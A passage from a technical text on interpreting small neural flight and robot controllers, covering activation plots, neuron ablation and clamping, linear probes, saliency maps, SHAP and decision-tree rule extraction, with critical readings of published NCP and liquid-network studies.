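| | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| | 5.6 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

### Activation plots

Plotted against time, the descent looks normal. The second neuron starts the drone moving down, both neurons are inactive while it coasts, and the first neuron slows it to a stop at the target. On the climb, however, the drone passes its target at about 0.4 m/s and settles half a metre too high.

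A plot over the state space explains the difference. It has z on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, and each point is coloured by which neuron is on. Two parallel lines, 2z + 3v = 0 and 2z + 3v = 1, divide the plane. The first neuron is on below the lower line, the second is on above the upper line, and neither is on between them.

The horizontal line v = 0 crosses this band from z = 0 to z = 0.5. A drone at rest anywhere in that range receives no command, so it can hover up to half a metre above its target without correction. Engineers call such a range a dead zone, and here it is a design fault. The drone that came from above ended up controlled by the first neuron, whose command fades to zero at z = 0, while the one that came from below ended up controlled by the second, whose command fades to zero at z = 0.5. The second neuron's bias of −1 causes the dead zone. Setting that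 bias to 0 would move the upper line onto the lower one and close the band.

Wind makes the fault worse. A steady downward push of 0.1 m/s² would leave the drone 0.05 metres below its target, while an equal upward push would leave it 0.55 metres above. A change from the first to the second could therefore move the drone by 0.6 metres, compared with 0.1 metres without the dead zone.

Someone who logged only the descent would have missed all this and would probably have mislabelled the second neuron. During the descent, that neuron is on only while the drone is well above its target, which suggests the label "too high". During the climb, it switches on while the drone is still 0.26 metres below the target, because it responds to height and climb rate together.

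A quadcopter's state has a dozen dimensions, but a plot shows only two of them. The engineer can plot a slice, which shows the neuron's activation as two inputs vary and the rest stay at their hover values, or can plot logged states as dots coloured by activation. A slice may include states that the drone never reaches. In a plot of logged states, two dots at the same place may have different colours because the states differ in a variable that isn't plotted. Drawing slices at several flight speeds helps, since a neuron that barely responds near hover may respond strongly at 5 m/s.

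*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a plot of this kind for a neuron in an NCP that steers a car. The car's state has five dimensions, but lane keeping depends mainly on the distance from the lane centre and the heading error. The neuron's response, plotted over those two dimensions, varied more finely when the car was to the right of the centre. The engineer still has to find out whether this makes the car steer better on that side.

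### Activation patterns

The altitude controller's three possible patterns divide its behaviour into three formulas:

| Pattern | When it occurs | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Only h1 on | 2z + 3v below 0 | −2z − 3v |
| Both off | 2z + 3v from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Only h2 on | 2z + 3v above 1 | 1 − 2z − 3v |

For a larger ReLU network, a program can write each time step's on/off pattern as a string of ones and zeros, then count how often each string occurs and which strings follow it. It can also compute each pattern's linear formula and check the size and sign of every gain. In the altitude controller, this check would have found the dead zone without a plot, because the gains on height and climb rate are both zero when the two neurons are off. The same check works on the 96 neurons of PX4's neural mode, where inspecting every plot would be impractical.

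Patterns that appear for only a step or two are worth examining because they often occur in unusual states. A run-time monitor can also raise an alarm when it detects a pattern that never occurred in testing.

A neuron that stays off throughout a log may still be essential. The first neuron never switches on during the first two seconds of the descent, so an engineer might delete it to save memory. Without it, the drone would coast through its target and keep sinking. Deleting a neuron is also a form of compression, and Cao and colleagues point out that compressing a network after training invalidates any statistical guarantee established for the original.

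In a tanh network, the nearest equivalent to an activation pattern is a record of when each neuron's output is close to −1 or 1, where it barely responds to further changes in its input.

### Correlating neurons with commands

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two recorded quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising one. During the first half-second of the descent, the correlation between h2 and the command is exactly −1. The first neuron's activation doesn't change in that time, so its correlation with any other quantity is undefined.

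Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, developed a related method for the worm-inspired controllers that preceded today's NCPs. They trained their version of the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit, with 11 neurons and 28 synapses, to park a wheeled robot in simulation, and the trained circuit then parked a real one. Their plots of each neuron's activity along the parking path showed that the command neuron AVA was highly active in right turns and AVB in left turns.

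To quantify this, they in effect plotted each neuron's output against a motor neuron's and measured the slope between successive points. A positive slope means that both outputs rose or both fell. They then used a histogram of the slopes to classify each neuron as a positive contributor, a negative one, or one that switches between the two. For the motor neuron that turned the robot right, AVA was classified as positive, the interneuron PVC as negative, and AVB as switching.

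As printed, the rule can never classify a neuron as switching. It counts a neuron as positive if it has more than half as many positive slopes as negative ones, as negative if the reverse holds, and as switching if neither holds. But at least one of these conditions always holds, and sometimes both do, as with 60 positive slopes and 40 negative ones. Hasani and colleagues presumably used a different threshold. Anyone who reuses the method should choose one explicitly, such as two-thirds of the slopes having the same sign.

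The method also measures only whether outputs change together, and many things change together on a single parking path. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, an earlier version of the work, the sensory neurons PVD and PLM carry the robot's x and y positions. The later paper lists both neurons as negative contributors to right turns. If the neurons carried the same positions there, that result could simply reflect where on the path the robot turned right. The case for AVA is stronger because AVA connects to the right-turn motor neuron.

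However, the wiring alone does not determine a neuron's role. The earlier paper describes the same circuit after training on several tasks. When it balanced a pendulum, AVA and AVB worked against each other, one for each side. When it drove an underpowered car up a hill, they were not fully opposed. An engineer who retrains a controller therefore has to interpret its neurons again.

Suppose the altitude controller had a third neuron that computed the same thing as h2 but had an output weight of zero. Its correlation with the command would match h2's in every flight, but it would have no effect on the drone. The zero would be easy to spot in a two-layer network, but in a recurrent network, where each neuron acts through several others, you usually can't tell from one weight whether a neuron has an effect.

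In *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*, Tylkin, Wang and colleagues (2022) later trained NCPs to fly drones to goals and avoid moving obstacles. One NCP ran on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a computer the size of a stick of gum, and controlled a DJI Tello, a small commercial quadcopter. The researchers argue that the small number of neurons lets people interpret and question the policy neuron by neuron. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight* reports that the network takes up 200 KB of memory. If most of that is parameters, there would be about 50,000 of them at 32 bits each, far more than a few dozen sparsely wired neurons need, so examining only the neurons would miss most of the system. Wrafter (2021), a co-author of that paper, provides simulated aircraft and quadcopters for similar experiments in the thesis *Autonomous Flight Arcade*, and also reports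 interpretable NCPs.

### Silencing and clamping neurons

Ablation is the removal of a neuron from a network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, describes two common forms. Zero ablation sets the neuron's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over the training data. Zero ablation suits a ReLU neuron because the neuron outputs zero when it is off. Mean ablation is usually better for a tanh or NCP neuron, because its output may rarely be near zero in normal flight, and setting it to zero can then disturb the rest of the network more than removing its signal would.

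This is what happens when each neuron of the altitude controller is silent from the start:

| Start, at rest | Both working | h1 silenced | h2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m above | settles at the target | sinks past the target at 0.27 m/s | stays 1 m above |
| 1 m below | settles 0.5 m above the target | stays 1 m below | climbs past the target at 0.54 m/s |

An engineer who had labelled the neurons "push up when too low" and "push down when too high" would have predicted the two cases in which the drone stays put. The two runaway cases show that the neurons also brake the drone, the first by stopping descents and the second by stopping climbs.

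To see the effect of removing a neuron, the engineer has to fly the drone again, at least in simulation, rather than just replay the log. Replaying the descent without h1 never changes the command by more than 0.15 m/s², which looks small compared with the opening command of 1 m/s². But when the drone flies in closed loop without h1, each missing correction leaves it sinking faster than it should, and it passes its target without slowing just under four seconds into the flight.

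Clamping a neuron, which means holding it at a chosen value, allows a more exact test. If h2 is held at 0.2, the drone can hover only when the first neuron also outputs 0.2, which happens at z = −0.1, so the drone should settle 10 centimetres below its target. This prediction is less likely to come true by chance than "the drone will fly worse".

Ablating neurons one at a time can fail to reveal a function that several of them share. Suppose two identical neurons replace h2, each with half its output weight. If either one is silenced, a drone that starts a metre too high still descends to its target and settles there, coasting at 0.23 m/s instead of 0.27. Someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters, but if both are silenced, the drone never descends. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation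 as a first step that tests whether a component is necessary. Either neuron here could fail that test despite making half of h2's original contribution, because the other is enough to bring the drone down.

The remedy is to silence neurons in groups. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes Neuron Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou's method for scoring each neuron's importance while accounting for its interactions with the others. In a very small network, an engineer doesn't need to estimate the scores. The 4 × 4 quadcopter network from Cao and colleagues has eight hidden neurons, so the engineer can simulate all 256 combinations of silent and working neurons.

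A good test also includes manoeuvres that the neuron should not affect. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) applies this kind of test to a network trained on the board game Othello. For each of the 60 squares where a move is possible, the researchers identified neurons that seemed to respond when a particular pattern of pieces made that move legal. They silenced those neurons in two sets of positions, one where that pattern made the move legal and one where a different pattern did. If the interpretation is right, the network's probability for the move should fall in the first set and hardly change in the second. Similarly, an engineer who silences a drone's supposed right-turn neuron should also test left turns and hovers. If those get worse too, the neuron does something more general than control right turns.

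Changing the state instead of the neuron can show when the neuron is active, but it doesn't isolate the neuron's effect on the action. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. One neuron, the largest contributor to firing the left engine, was active when the craft was to the right of the landing pad. When the researchers moved the craft to the left, the neuron switched off and the network fired the main engine instead. They took this as confirmation that the neuron triggers the correction from the right. But moving the craft also changed the input to every other neuron, including the two next-largest contributors to the same action, so any of them could have caused the change of engine. Keeping the neuron on while moving the craft would separate its effect from theirs.

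*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) directly adjusts neurons in larger robot controllers, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It finds neurons associated with features of the movement by translating each neuron's output into the model's vocabulary and looking for relevant words. It then raises or lowers their activations while the robot works, using either a PID controller or a second learned controller to decide by how much. A small flight network has no vocabulary, so an engineer has to label its neurons from flight logs instead, but can adjust them in the same way.

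A drone with a silenced neuron may crash, so these tests should start in simulation. Real flights need a tether or a switch that immediately returns control to a conventional autopilot.

### Linear probes for recurrent networks

A linear probe looks for information that is spread across a recurrent network's stored values. It combines them in a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + b

The m's are the stored values, and the estimate is of a quantity the engineer knows in simulation, such as wind speed or payload. The engineer records many simulated flights in which that quantity varies, fits the weights on some of them and tests the estimate on the others. The engineer should split the data by whole flights, because consecutive time steps are nearly identical and a random split of the steps would make the probe look better than it is.

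Eschmann and colleagues fitted a probe to RAPTOR's memory, and it accounted for about 95% of the variation in the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how well a probe could estimate the ratio without the memory. A drone with a high ratio hovers with low motor commands, and RAPTOR receives its own last commands as input, so a probe fitted to recent inputs might also estimate the ratio well. If it did almost as well, we would learn little from the 95% figure about what the memory adds.

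*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares how well a simulated fruit fly's coming turns can be predicted from its neural activity and from its recent forward and turning speeds. It fits the same decoder to both, and includes the speeds because an agent that has settled into a regular routine is easy to predict from its behaviour alone. One agent's neural activity predicted turns with 82% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for recordings from real flies, but a high score means less if the agent's recent movements also predict its next turn.

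An engineer can test whether the network uses the information a probe finds by shifting the stored values in flight. Adding (δ / Σwᵢ²) × wᵢ to each stored value mᵢ, where wᵢ is the probe's weight for that value, raises the probe's estimate by exactly δ. If RAPTOR uses its estimate of the thrust-to-weight ratio, raising that estimate should lower the motor commands, because a stronger drone needs less throttle to hover. The engineer can compare this with the effect of a shift of the same size in a random direction. If the random shift changes the commands just as much, the network is probably reacting to unfamiliar values rather than to the ratio.

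In an NCP, each neuron's time constant is also worth plotting. Hasani and colleagues found that the time constants of AVA and PVC varied far more than those of the other neurons as the robot parked, and linked this to the two neurons' role in switching between phases of the manoeuvre.

### Retrieving camera frames

An engineer can't plot a neuron's response to every possible image, so the simplest alternative is to sort the recorded frames by the neuron's activation and look at the few dozen with the highest values. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* pairs its plot of the steering neuron with camera images selected this way.

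The frames with the highest activations can mislead if they come from one stretch of flight, because they share lighting and background as well as whatever the neuron detects. Limiting the number of frames taken from each flight reduces this problem. The engineer should also view frames with medium and low activations, because a neuron that seems to detect chairs may respond to red objects in general. To test this, the engineer can recolour or remove the chair in an image and see whether the activation changes.

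### Saliency maps and the liquid-network flights

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the network. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) used such maps alongside an unusually large set of real drone flights. They trained six kinds of network to fly a quadcopter to a target using only its camera, by imitating a human pilot in a forest. All six used a convolutional network to process the image, but each had a different type of network after it to produce the commands. Two of these were liquid networks, an NCP and a closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). The CfC replaces the NCP's differential equation with a formula that approximates its solution and runs faster.

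The target in these tests was a red camping chair about 10 metres away. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair centred in view for 10 seconds. Each network flew 40 times in each of four places, and the patio had other chairs in view as distractions. These are the numbers of successful flights:

| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Urban lawn | Urban patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
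| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NCP | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |

Chahine and colleagues write that both liquid networks outperformed the others, but on the lawn the LSTM network succeeded slightly more often than the NCP. The evidence for the CfC is stronger. It did far better than the other networks on the lawn, and in a separate test that started 20 metres from the chair, it succeeded in 9 flights out of 10, compared with 5 for the NCP and none for the LSTM network. Even the CfC missed the chair in about a third of the patio flights. In MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the performance remarkable but said its wider value depends on whether other experiments confirm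 it.

The saliency maps came from VisualBackProp, which averages the outputs of each convolutional layer into a single map. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges the map to the size of the previous layer's map, multiplies the two, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the image. Pixels that excite every layer score highly. The liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair more clearly from the start of the flight than the other networks' maps did. Chahine and colleagues offer this as evidence that the liquid networks had learned which parts of the scene matter.

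In some of Chahine and colleagues' flights, the LSTM network's map highlighted the chair, but the drone flew away from it or towards a distraction. VisualBackProp covers only the convolutional layers, so a map can correctly show what those layers pick out without showing how the recurrent network behind them uses it. Training on artificially altered images improved the maps of all six networks, but it did not make all of them fly reliably in new places. Chahine and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the LSTM network may represent the scene in incompatible ways, but they acknowledge that a distraction in the scene could also explain the failures. Removing the distraction directly from the convolutional features would help to distinguish between these explanations.

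Changing the chair gave more direct evidence of what the networks depended on. Turning it by 90 or 180 degrees on the lawn halved the LSTM network's success rate, while the CfC lost only about 10% at 90 degrees. When a black curtain hid part of the chair, the NCP did as well as before, but the CfC, the better flier, lost about 30%. Saliency maps alone would not have revealed this difference.

In an NCP, the time constants change in flight while the trained weights stay fixed. MIT News attributes the networks' interpretability to parameters that change over time, but if anything the changing time constants make the neurons harder to interpret.

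### SHAP and the bee-inspired drone

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the change in a network's output among its inputs when they change from reference values to their actual values. An input's SHAP value is the average effect of changing that input, taken over every possible order of changing the inputs one at a time. The values add up to the total change in output. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so SHAP programs estimate the average.

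Two inputs can be changed in two orders. For example, at z = 0.4 and v = 0.2, the altitude controller has 2z + 3v = 1.4 and gives a command of −0.4. The reference is hovering at the target. Changing only the height or only the climb rate from its reference value leaves the command at zero, because either state lies in the dead zone. The input changed second therefore gets the full −0.4, and averaging over the two orders gives each input a SHAP value of −0.2.

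SHAP values depend on the reference state. The command is also zero when the drone hovers 0.5 metres above the target, and using that state as the reference changes the SHAP values to +0.1 for height and −0.5 for climb rate. Height now opposes the downward command instead of contributing half of it, although neither the network nor the drone's state has changed. Anyone who reports SHAP values for a controller therefore needs to say which reference they used and why.

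*Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to a simulated quadcopter that, like honeybees, navigates by optic flow, the apparent motion of objects across its view. The network took in the speed and direction of the flow at each pixel and commanded horizontal acceleration, while the simulator held the height constant. It had one convolutional layer, one layer of tanh neurons and an output layer. The researchers trained four copies independently with PPO in six tunnels containing columns, rewarding new forward progress and penalizing crashes.

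They then recorded several flights by one of the four networks and used its observations to compute SHAP values for all four. They smoothed the absolute values and averaged them over the networks. The highest values were at the nearest edges of obstacles, where the flow changes abruptly, followed by areas of fast flow such as the middle of a close obstacle. All four networks showed this pattern. Rajbhandari and colleagues infer that the drone steers away from fast flow and gives extra weight to edges, because a thin column would otherwise occupy too little of the view to affect its course.

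The agreement between four networks makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one training run. The steering explanation is less certain. Without signs, the values do not show whether an edge makes the drone move away or closer. Three of the four networks were also evaluated on views from another network's flights. The simulator computed the flow from the drone's true speed and distances and removed the effect of its rotation, so the edges were much cleaner than they would be from a real camera.

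An engineer could test the explanation by blurring the flow at an obstacle's edges, leaving the rest of the view unchanged, and checking whether the drone still steers around the obstacle. Rajbhandari and colleagues instead plan to write simple control laws based on the behaviour they observed and see whether these produce similar SHAP maps. If such a law guided the drone safely through the tunnels, it would be useful in itself, since people could read it. It would also show that steering by edges and fast flow is enough to get through, but the trained network might still be doing something else.

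## Fitting a decision tree to each neuron

Plots show when a neuron is active, but someone still has to describe the pattern in words. A decision tree can partly automate this. It is a flowchart of threshold tests, such as "is the climb rate above 0.4 m/s?", that starts at a single test (the root) and ends at one of several predictions (the leaves). In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) fitted a small tree to each neuron of a controller and read the trees as rules. They also proposed three scores for comparing how readable different networks are. They tested their methods on a simulated pendulum, running robot and car, but not on a drone, so their results apply to flight controllers only by analogy.

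### From recordings to rules

The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network and record the state and every neuron's activation at each time step. Wang and colleagues recorded 100 runs per task.
2. For each neuron, fit a tree that predicts its activation from the state. The fitting program tries thresholds on every state variable, splits the data where this reduces the squared error most, and repeats the process on each side of the split.
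3. Read each route from the root to a leaf, called a decision path, as a rule. The rule consists of the tests along the path, joined by "and".
4. Pair each recorded activation with the decision path that its state follows, and train a classifier to predict the path from the activation alone.

The last step is for controllers that steer by camera, because their software may not have an accurate measurement of the state during operation. The classifier lets the software identify a rule from the neuron's activation instead. A drone with a state estimator can skip this step and run the tree on the estimated state.

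Wang and colleagues limited each tree to three tests in a row, which allows at most eight rules per neuron. They also required every leaf to cover at least 10% of the recorded time steps.

The altitude controller illustrates these steps and where they can go wrong. In the six logged moments of its descent from one metre above the target, the second neuron's activation is 1.00 at a height error of 1.00 metre, 0.47 at 0.99 metres, and zero from 0.90 metres down. The best single test is whether the height error z exceeds 0.945 metres, halfway between 0.90 and 0.99. The tree predicts an activation of about 0.74 above that threshold and zero below it, and the rule is "the drone is more than 0.945 metres above its target". A classifier trained on the same six moments selects this rule whenever the activation exceeds 0.235, halfway between 0 and 0.47.

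During the climb from below, the neuron's activation reaches 0.25 when the drone is 0.18 metres above its target, and the classifier wrongly selects the rule for a drone more than 0.945 metres too high. Adding the climb to the training data would improve the tree but could not fully repair the classifier, because its only input is the activation, and different states can produce the same activation. For example, the activation is 0.25 whenever 2z + 3v = 1.25, which is true both of a drone hovering 0.625 metres too high and of one passing its target at 0.42 m/s.

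Each test in the tree uses one variable, but the neuron responds to a sum of two, so the tree can only approximate the slanted line 2z + 3v = 1 with a staircase of height and speed thresholds. If the engineer gives the fitting program 2z + 3v as an extra variable, a single test separates the neuron's on and off states exactly.

### The pendulum tree

In the pendulum task, a motor with limited torque has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. The state has two parts: the angle θ, which is zero when the rod is upright, and the angular velocity θ̇, which is positive when the rod turns clockwise. Wang and colleagues published the rules for every neuron they examined. These are the rules for one command neuron in a neural circuit policy (NCP), the sparsely wired recurrent network described earlier:

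| Angular velocity (rad/s) | Angle (rad) | What the pendulum is doing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 or below | any | swinging anticlockwise |
| −0.33 to 0.44 | any | almost still |
| above 0.44 | −1.31 or below | swinging clockwise, low on one side |
| above 0.44 | −1.31 to 1.44 | swinging clockwise, within about 80° of upright |
| above 0.44 | above 1.44 | swinging clockwise, low on the other side |

The tree first tests whether θ̇ is at most 0.44. A pendulum at θ = 0.5 turning at 1 rad/s fails this test, so the remaining tests concern its angle, and they lead to the fourth rule. The tree makes three distinctions among clockwise swings and none among anticlockwise ones, so this neuron's activation depends on position mainly when the rod turns clockwise. The rules don't give the network's torque command, which also depends on the other neurons.

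Some of the published rules for other neurons are listed only as "conflict", meaning that their tests contradict each other. A path in a single tree cannot contain such a contradiction, because every leaf contains recorded states that passed all its tests. The likely cause is rounding. Two thresholds that differ only in the third decimal place look identical when printed to two, so the narrow band between them disappears. That band can still hold 10% of the data if the pendulum spends much of its time almost motionless near upright. If a drone hovered for most of its log, the trees would likewise use up their few leaves on tiny differences between hovers.

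### The three measures

Wang and colleagues call a network disentangled if each neuron tracks its own part of the task. They use the rules from all the neurons' trees as a stand-in for these parts, since nobody knows in advance what the parts of a control task are. Each measure compares activations with this shared list of rules.

**Variance** measures how much a neuron's activation varies while the state stays on one decision path:

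variance = average over neurons of [average over paths of Var(z / Z)]

Here z is the activation and Z is the neuron's range. A lower score is better. The NCP scored 0.024 on the pendulum, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 15% of the range.

**The mutual information gap** measures whether one neuron tracks a rule much better than any other does. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about whether the rule holds, which is 1 bit if it holds half the time. For a rule P, the gap is

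gap = [I(z*; P) − max over other neurons j of (I(zⱼ; P) − I(zⱼ; P; Qⱼ))] / H(P)

where z* is the activation of the neuron that is most informative about P. Qⱼ is the rule that neuron j tracks best, and the term with three entries is the information that zⱼ, P and Qⱼ share. Subtracting it avoids penalising neuron j for a link with P that exists only because P and Qⱼ tend to be true together. The network's score is the average gap over all rules, and higher is better.

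Suppose the rule "the drone is above its target" holds in half of all time steps. Neurons A and B are each on in half the steps, but A matches the rule 90% of the time and B only 75%. A therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the rule, and B carries 0.19. Without the correction, the gap is 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34 bits. If B's best rule is instead "the drone is climbing", and the two rules share 0.10 bits, only 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 bits are subtracted for B, and the gap rises to 0.53 − 0.09 = 0.44 bits.

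If B's best rule is also "the drone is above its target", the correction cancels all of B's information about that rule, and the gap rises to 0.53, as if B carried no information. As printed, the formula therefore doesn't penalise two neurons for having the same best rule, although such overlap can cause an engineer who silences neurons one at a time to miss a function. Wang and colleagues also couldn't compute the shared information exactly. They subtracted an upper limit on it instead, so their published gaps are either correct or too high.

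**Modularity** measures whether a neuron carries information about only one rule:

modularity = average over neurons of [1 − Σ (corrected I for each other rule)² / ((K − 1) × (I for the best rule)²)]

K is the total number of rules, and the correction works as before. A perfect score is 1, but a neuron that clearly mixes two rules can score almost as high. For example, with 11 rules, a neuron that carries 0.5 bits of information about one rule, 0.3 bits about another and none about the rest scores 1 − 0.09 / (10 × 0.25) = 0.96. This may be why all the networks in the three tasks scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

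### Results in three simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues compared six architectures: a fully connected network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), an LSTM, an ODE-RNN, a closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) and an NCP. They matched the number of neurons rather than parameters, and examined 4 neurons per network for the pendulum, 10 for HalfCheetah (the two-legged running task) and 8 for driving. The LSTM effectively had twice as many neurons, because each of its units stores two numbers. The driving networks received camera images from a simulator. The simulator used about two hours of real driving data, according to the 2022 version of the study, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*.

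| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP's mutual information gap | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 |
| Best rival's gap | 0.306 (ODE-RNN) | 0.188 (ODE-RNN) | 0.195 (LSTM) |
| NCP's rules per neuron | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| Fewest among rivals | 4.70 (CfC) | 5.62 (LSTM) | 3.88 (GRU) |
| Tests in all the NCP's published rules | 26 | 81 | 66 |
| Fewest among rivals | 20 (CfC) | 148 (LSTM) | 60 (GRU) |

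The NCP had the largest gap in every task. In HalfCheetah, however, its lead of 0.028 is smaller than the 0.042 spread across its five training runs. Its lead in driving is much larger but appears to come from one run of each network. The NCP had clearly the smallest trees in HalfCheetah, but the GRU's were slightly smaller in driving. On the pendulum, the NCP controlled the rod less well than four of the five other networks, so its simplicity there could come partly from simpler behaviour.

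The strongest evidence that the trees describe something real comes from removing neurons. In the driving NCP, the trees for two of the eight command neurons depended mostly on the car's speed, and the program found no useful split for a third. Wang and colleagues suspected that these three neurons mattered little for staying in the lane. Removing any one of them left the car completing at least 97% of the route without a crash, while removing any of the other five cut this to 29% or less. A random choice of three neurons from the eight would pick the right three only once in 56 attempts. This is only one network, and a neuron without a usable tree could matter in another, for instance if it stores information about the past.

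### How far the scores measure readability

The trees being evaluated also supply the rules they are judged against, so changing the tree settings changes the standard too. Wang and colleagues tested this on the pendulum by raising the minimum leaf size from 10% to 20% of the data. The fully connected network's gap rose from 0.301 to 0.380 and the NCP's fell to 0.343, which reversed their ranking even though the networks had not changed. Anyone comparing two controllers this way should repeat the comparison with several settings and distrust a ranking that changes.

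Wang and colleagues linked the scores to human understanding mainly through earlier research, which found that people take longer to follow explanations with more and longer rules. They ranked the networks by each measure and by the number and length of their rules, then computed how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The mutual information gap agreed best overall, with values for rule count and rule length of 0.43 and 0.51 on the pendulum, 0.42 and 0.50 in HalfCheetah, and 0.66 and 0.77 in driving. Wang and colleagues concluded that agreement improves as tasks become more complex.

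That conclusion rests on the driving result, because the figures for the other two tasks are almost the same. Recomputing the driving figures from the published scores shows that they are based on rankings of just six networks. A random ordering of six networks would produce agreement of at least 0.77 about one time in 20, and at least 0.66 about one time in 11. The rule counts and lengths also come from the same trees as the gap, so they could partly agree with it even if neither had much to do with readability.

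Wang and colleagues also ran a study with ten people. Each participant saw a camera image and the rules taken from a driving network's neurons, then chose between the network's actual steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with rules from NCPs and 60% with rules from other networks, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear how much the rules helped, because participants never had to answer from the image alone, and a picture of a road that bends left is already a good clue to the steering. Participants marked the NCP rules as unhelpful only 3% of the time, although they failed to pick the right angle in about 35% of cases. A reviewer could likewise find a set of rules helpful and still predict the controller badly.

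A more direct check is whether the rule named from a neuron's activation is true at that moment. For the NCPs, 47% of the tests in the named rule were correct on the pendulum, 59% in HalfCheetah and 60% in driving. Most of the other models did worse. The printed formula writes every test as "at most", so if the program followed it literally, it would have counted correct "greater than" tests as errors, and the true figures would be higher. The published figures are far too low for software that has to tell a pilot what the controller is responding to.

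### The neuron that was supposed to predict falls

One HalfCheetah neuron looked useful for safety. Wang and colleagues report that this command neuron was most active in situations that could upset the robot's stride. They linked one range of its activation to a foot touching down too early, and another, below −0.914, to the body flipping forward. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* suggests monitoring these ranges to detect failures. As evidence, the later paper gives the average reward, which here measures forward progress, over the next few time steps:

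| Steps later | After "early touchdown" | After all other steps | After "forward flip" | After all other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.41 | 6.24 | 7.15 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.41 | 6.23 | 6.43 | 5.79 |
| 3 | 6.05 | 6.03 | 5.39 | 6.43 |
| 4 | 6.73 | 5.81 | 5.00 | 6.66 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the first column as a foot braking the robot, and the third as a flip that throws the body forward and leaves it in a poor position to continue.

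The table also reveals how often the neuron was in each range, which the paper doesn't state. The average over all time steps has to be almost the same whether we look one step ahead or four. If the neuron was in the "forward flip" range for a share p of the steps, then

7.15p + 5.36(1 − p) = 5.00p + 6.66(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.38. The other rows give nearly the same answer, and the same calculation for "early touchdown" gives 0.24. An alarm based on the two ranges would therefore sound for about 60% of the run. The average reward works out at about 6.0 per step, slightly above the NCP's average of 5.8 over all its training runs, so this robot was running well for most of that time.

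The simplest explanation is that both ranges mainly mark ordinary parts of the stride, since the body speeds up and slows down with every step. The tree settings support this, because each leaf had to cover at least 10% of the recording and so could not be reserved for a rare event. A fair test of a failure detector would be to label the falls, then count how many the neuron signalled in advance and how many alarms it raised during normal running.

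### Searching for combinations of concepts

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* finds rules in a different way. It treats each neuron as on or off, with an activation threshold of zero, and searches for a logical description of the states in which the neuron is on. The description is built from simple statements, called atomic concepts, that are each true or false in a given state. For the Lunar Lander task, which simulates a spacecraft, these include whether position, speed or angle falls within a certain interval and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers chose the intervals by hand in the first version of the paper, but a later version derives them automatically.

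The search joins pairs of concepts with "and" or "or", or negates them. It scores each result by how well it matches the neuron, keeps the best ten, and combines those again until the descriptions contain up to five concepts. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

J = steps where the neuron is on and the description is true / steps where at least one of these holds

If a neuron is on in 100 steps, a description is true in 120, and both hold in 90, then J = 90 / 130 = 0.69.

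The researchers sampled 10,000 states and examined the second hidden layer of networks with 64 neurons per layer. One Lunar Lander neuron matched "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground". Another matched "the craft is nearly upright and the left leg is off the ground". In a network that plays blackjack, a neuron matched "the player's total is 17 or more" with a score of 0.92.

A high score can be misleading if the neuron is on most of the time. If a neuron is on in 95% of states, the description "always true" scores 0.95. Another blackjack neuron scored 0.89 with "the player's total is not 9, 10 or 11", which is true of most hands. The researchers excluded neurons that were on in fewer than 5% of states but set no upper limit. Reporting the score of "always true" next to each result would show how much the description adds.

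To test each description, the researchers changed the state so that the description became false, then checked whether the neuron switched off and the action changed. When they reduced a player's total from 20 to 14, the neuron for high totals switched off and the network drew a card instead of stopping. But a competent network should make that change whatever this neuron does, so the result doesn't show that the neuron caused it. The spacecraft test discussed earlier has the same weakness.

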